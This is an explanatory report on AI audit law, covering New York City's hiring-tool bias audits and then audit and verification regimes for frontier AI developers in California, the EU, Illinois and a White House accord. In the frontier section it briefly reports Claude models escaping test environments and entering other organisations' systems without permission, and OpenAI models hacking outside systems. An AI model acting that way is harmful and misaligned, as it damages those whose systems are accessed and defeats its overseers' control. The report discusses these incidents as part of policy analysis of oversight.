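In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models. The company's real cut-off was 50 points out of 100. The researchers made 20 comparisons between results at the median and at the cut-off, covering sex and ethnicity. In three, the ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. One of these differences was trivial, a fall from 0.80 to 0.79, but in the other two the ratio for people of two or more ethnicities fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and from 0.88 to 0.78. In a fourth comparison,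 the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median.

The two measures therefore agreed in 16 of 20 cases, so the median has some use. But this company's cut-off was fairly close to the middle of the scores, and the gap could be wider at an employer that interviews one applicant in fifty. Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs. They acknowledge that if the employer has a fixed cut-off, it is simpler to test that one.

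### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City.

The sample consisted mainly of companies that recruit Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. Before drawing the final sample at random, the researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which, if anything, inflated the count.

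The roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily all break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has chosen not to publish or has put somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have.

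When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well be right, but Reid Skibell, an employment lawyer, told Law360 that employers "can sort of unilaterally opt out of" the law. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which suggests that the law can change behaviour.

Employers with bad results have a particular reason not to publish them, because a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue. If the chance of a fine is 1%, even the theoretical maximum of $547,500 costs an employer only $5,475 a year on average, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

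The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

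### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%, so this figure conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to.

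Missing data makes many of the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The auditor must publish the number of these people but leaves them out of the calculation. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

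s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate is 45/150, or 30%, and their ratio falls to 0.60. If the tool instead selected all 50 women, their ratio rises to about 1.27.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require.

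About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does, so such an audit contains no information about the tool. When an audit uses data pooled from several employers, readers often can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

The researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, but others may have skipped the yearly audit.

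### What auditors found when they did the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the aim of the law but didn't think it worked well. The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to release them, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also points out that the rules don't settle how auditors should get access to a tool.

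Even with access, the auditor had a lot of freedom. The same interviewee said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that "would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were men, because half the US population is, so the resulting ratio couldn't show how the tool treated men and women.

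The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several combined these roles, which ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow a certifier to do. Some employers had used another of their departments as the independent auditor, although the city's rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

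Auditors also reported benefits. Some clients who had at first denied that their tool could be biased came to accept that it might be, and began to keep better records. The auditors were judging the value of their own work, but their accounts suggest that the law made some companies examine tools they had trusted without checking.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His office had also criticised public agencies' oversight of their own AI. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local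 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these bias audits.

The 17 potential violations are unproven, and some may involve the same company. But judgement alone can't explain such a large difference, especially as the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

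All 32 companies had already published an audit. The department got their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It had therefore checked only employers that acted as if the law applied to them, and the review couldn't show how many others had wrongly decided they were exempt.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would only partly help, because the department also asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which applicants can hardly do if the employer never mentioned a tool.

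The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It had hardly looked for such evidence, so its reply is not very reassuring. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

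In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described tighter enforcement as possible if the department followed the recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

The law's test of independence applies only after an employer has decided that it needs an auditor. To decide, the employer privately assesses how much its recruiters rely on a tool, and it has reasons to conclude that they don't rely on it much. An employer that wrongly concludes this skips the audit, the publication and the notice. Canada's questionnaire and the EU AI Act's exemption also rely on self-assessment, but unlike New York City's rules, both require a written record that outsiders or regulators can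 check.

Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would make it much easier to check whether the law covers a tool. But it would also bring in tools that hardly affect decisions, and employers would lose an incentive to rely less on software. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the audit is cheap, but less so for a small employer that has to pay for its own.

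Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and they want the agency to keep all the audits in one public place. Researchers would no longer need hundreds of hours to find the audits, and employers couldn't quietly replace an old report. Registration wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly think they are exempt, so it would work best with the wider definition.

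From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell people when an automated tool is a substantial factor in an employment decision, but they don't have to commission a bias audit. Courts may take any testing for bias into account in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test. But the duty to give notice depends on how much the tool influences the decision, and, as in New York City, the employer is the one who knows how much it does.

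Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems, running the tool alongside the developer and the auditor to check the data. Gujarat's random checks on pollution auditors worked on the same principle. In New York City, the sample should also include employers that have published nothing. Inspectors should ask to see which software these employers use and watch how recruiters use the results.

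## Self-assessment and outside audit of the most capable AI models

No audit law like New York City's applies yet to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Illinois has passed the first US law requiring them to hire an outside auditor, but the audits don't start until 2028. For now, these frontier developers mostly assess themselves, and outsiders usually need their consent to test a model before release.

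### What developers assess themselves

A frontier developer usually starts with a framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models, how capable a model must be before the company treats it as dangerous, and what the company will do if a model reaches that level. Before a release, staff test the new model for those abilities, for example by giving it hacking exercises or asking it how to make a virus more infectious. The company then reports the results in a system card.

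The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. An internal group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leaders, who decided whether to release the model. OpenAI also set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results.

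A developer can also change what it tracks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 edition of its framework and planned to handle it through other policies. It could then follow the framework exactly without measuring how well a model persuades people.

Managers may also ignore a risk that their staff have found. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the executives had already been warned, and a longer list of risks would not have solved the problem.

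Tests can cause harm. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These disclosures support self-reporting, although they came after the models had left the test environments.

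### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessment, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

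Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act because all of them generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check their claims. Future lawmakers can learn from that evidence. This resembles the second aim Andrew Selbst identified in impact assessment laws, to create a record for regulators and the public. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

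The EU puts more weight on outside testing. In July 2025 the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. They must report to the EU's AI Office.

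Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already met the code's conditions. They are also exempt if they started looking for evaluators early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in testing for the risk in question and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

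The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. The developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so the AI Office would have to look closely at any developer that claims it found no qualified evaluator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes much of the text.

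The accord commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
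3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The board committee may be the most useful part. If executives dismiss a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did, the committee could still hear about it from the internal team or the outside auditor.

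Much of the accord is undefined. Besides the gaps Desai pointed out in the definition of an independent auditor, the four clauses don't define an independent board committee. They set no date for the first outside assessment and don't say how often to repeat it. Nobody has to publish the results, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitment. A company could satisfy the third clause by hiring either an accounting firm to review its procedures or a laboratory to attack its models, and these would produce very different evidence.

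The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

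The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law. Its supporters disagree about how much it achieves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### State laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

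Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law's duties resemble those in California and New York, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the yearly outside audit as new. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

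Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks and public reporting. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other, though the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The auditor needs relevant experience but doesn't need approval from a state body.

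The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must cover any significant breaches, the developer's internal controls, the audit method and the auditor's conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Both authorities can ask for access to the report, but the Act describes that access as "with redactions" too. Another section mentions unredacted reports in their possession, so it isn't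 clear whether they can demand the unredacted version.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A developer that expects the audit to reveal several breaches might find it cheaper to skip the audit.

In Illinois, it would be obvious if a large frontier developer skipped its audit. The state uses revenue and computing power to determine which developers need one. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have done so. Readers can compare that list with the published audits. In New York City, outsiders can't tell which employers should have published an audit, because that depends on how much recruiters rely on a tool.

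Two California laws passed in September 2026 set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider auditors' expertise, finances and independence from the companies they assess. Once approved, auditors report each year on their own methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to tell the state what they found at any company.

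AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct audits of a company's controls for complying with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

The rules on auditor independence became weaker as AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor can therefore apply for a job with the developer once the audit is over.

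Virginia has only commissioned a study of independent verification organisations for AI. HB 797 took effect in July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to consider whether the state could develop a framework for these organisations, which would assess whether AI systems meet standards for preventing injury and property damage. If the commission favoured the idea, it also had to examine whether the state could license them. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

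| Law | What is audited | Who may audit | Who sees the report | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with rules on frameworks and reporting | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No audit required | Sets criteria for state-approved organisations | No audit report required | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
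| California AB 1405 | Controls for complying with state law, if a company has an audit | Registered auditors | The audited company | Registration required from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No audit required | Licensing under study | Legislators receive the study | Study due 1 November 2026 |

### Following a framework and covering the right risks

An auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer has written a framework, followed it and published the required information. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, because the Act doesn't set them.

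Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least eight of ten simulated cyberattacks, and a new model completes seven. An auditor reads the logs, confirms the number and correctly reports that the developer followed its framework. The model could still be dangerous, because the threshold may be too high, the simulated attacks may be unlike real ones, or the danger may have nothing to do with hacking. To find out, someone has to ask why the developer chose these tests and thresholds, and then try others.

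The Act gives auditors some room to question what a framework omits, because the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. An auditor could point out that other companies test for a risk this developer ignores. However, a developer that explains why it doesn't follow a particular standard has arguably met the duty to describe its approach.

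The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the search, because it covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition therefore excludes unforeseeable harms and harms that build up gradually, such as a million people becoming dependent on a chatbot.

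The White House accord has a similar weakness, because the outside auditor checks whether controls work "as intended" and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The EU code does more to ensure broad coverage, since signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, and outsiders test the model itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This range is much broader than Illinois's definition, but someone still has to think of each particular harm.

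### What staff may tell an auditor

An evaluator often needs to talk to the people who built and tested a model, but without a clear rule, those employees may not know whether an honest answer is part of their job or a breach of confidentiality. A rule agreed before the evaluation could list the subjects staff may discuss, name someone who can quickly approve other requests, and protect employees who follow it. The evaluator could then record any refusal in its report.

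Illinois's law only partly addresses this problem. It protects employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or particular people inside the company. The list doesn't include the outside auditor. The section on audits guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention interviews with staff. An auditor could therefore receive every document it asks for without hearing from an engineer who thinks the documents are wrong.

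### Four levels of assurance

Two companies might both announce that they passed an outside audit, even though one auditor spent a week with the public product and the other spent months reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. A higher level means that readers can have more confidence in the auditor's conclusions, but not that the company is safer, since an AAL-2 audit could conclude that its controls are poor.

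| Level | What the auditor can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
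| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it has no model more capable than the one under test. At the lowest level, the auditor may have to accept this. With more access, she could compare the claim with records of how the developer uses its computers, and ask staff about projects that need a lot of computing power. At the highest level, she would need to rule out that the developer had falsified the records and hidden a model elsewhere. The paper calls for research and trials to make such a check possible.

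The paper also proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a result from testing a model without internet access would expire once the developer connected the model to the internet. Periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as management, and automated checks would look for changes in the product. An annual audit in Illinois could be out of date long before the next one.

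Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They have an interest in more auditing, but they rate even the best existing practice at the lowest of their four levels.

### Independent verification organisations

Governments are also considering a new kind of institution, the independent verification organisation. This would be an expert body, usually licensed by the state, that checks whether an AI system meets particular safety requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how such bodies could work. Besides the laws in California and Virginia, it lists a pilot programme in Connecticut that can select up to five organisations. Under a bill in the US Congress, organisations licensed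 by the Department of Commerce would assess large frontier developers every six months.

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the model version and intended use that the organisation examined. The organisation would record both, along with the people affected, the data involved and anything it left out. An updated model would need a new review. The same language model might need outside verification when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when a worker uses it to draft emails.

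Examining a single product would help the buyer of a ranking tool more than a general statement that the developer manages its risks well, but it could miss risks elsewhere in the company, such as a dangerous model that only employees use. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore favours examining the whole company. Both methods are useful, because a sensible company can still sell a biased hiring tool, and selling a harmless writing assistant doesn't prove that a company is careful.

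Kalkar and colleagues also criticise existing laws and proposals for concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. They want verification to cover ordinary uses of AI too, with lawmakers deciding which systems need it. Verification organisations would not decide which risks call for regulation, partly to prevent them from imposing their own political priorities. This is a reasonable limit on their power, but it could discourage them from pursuing unexpected harms. They could still be allowed to report anything serious they noticed, leaving lawmakers to decide what to do about it.

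In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator could see far more than one who only queries a model, but would need the company's cooperation every day. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over what these evaluators may publish already threaten their independence. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they too have a stake in how this market develops.

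### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The comparison shows why careful auditors are valuable, but it is less reassuring about careless ones. Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and Illinois has not created anything like the board that Congress later set up to oversee auditors.

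Confidentiality is a stronger argument for outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more information can't be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many security details secret and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. An auditor can examine those details and publish a conclusion. This works only if the auditor is independent and publishes enough about the method for readers to judge it.

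Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both California laws as a framework for safety and accountability. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as drafted. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a legislative hearing that the bill was "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

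The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its concern is justified. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessment will reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives, but acknowledges that researchers still struggle to design tests that measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. If a state makes audits compulsory too soon, auditors may settle on whatever is easiest to check.

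Waiting is also risky, since models may cause serious harm before experts agree on standards. A state could start by requiring auditors to check things that can be verified without a mature science of evaluation, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether it passed the results to its board. Illinois's audits could do much of this. Direct tests of the models would have to be developed at the same time, because these checks can't show whether the company tested for the right things.

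Other critics doubt that any form of auditing is enough. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the only way to reduce AI's risks is strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Audits and liability can support each other, but they can also conflict. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, unless the person harmed could prove otherwise.

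That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. It could also have helped them defend themselves in lawsuits over harms the certifier never examined. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.
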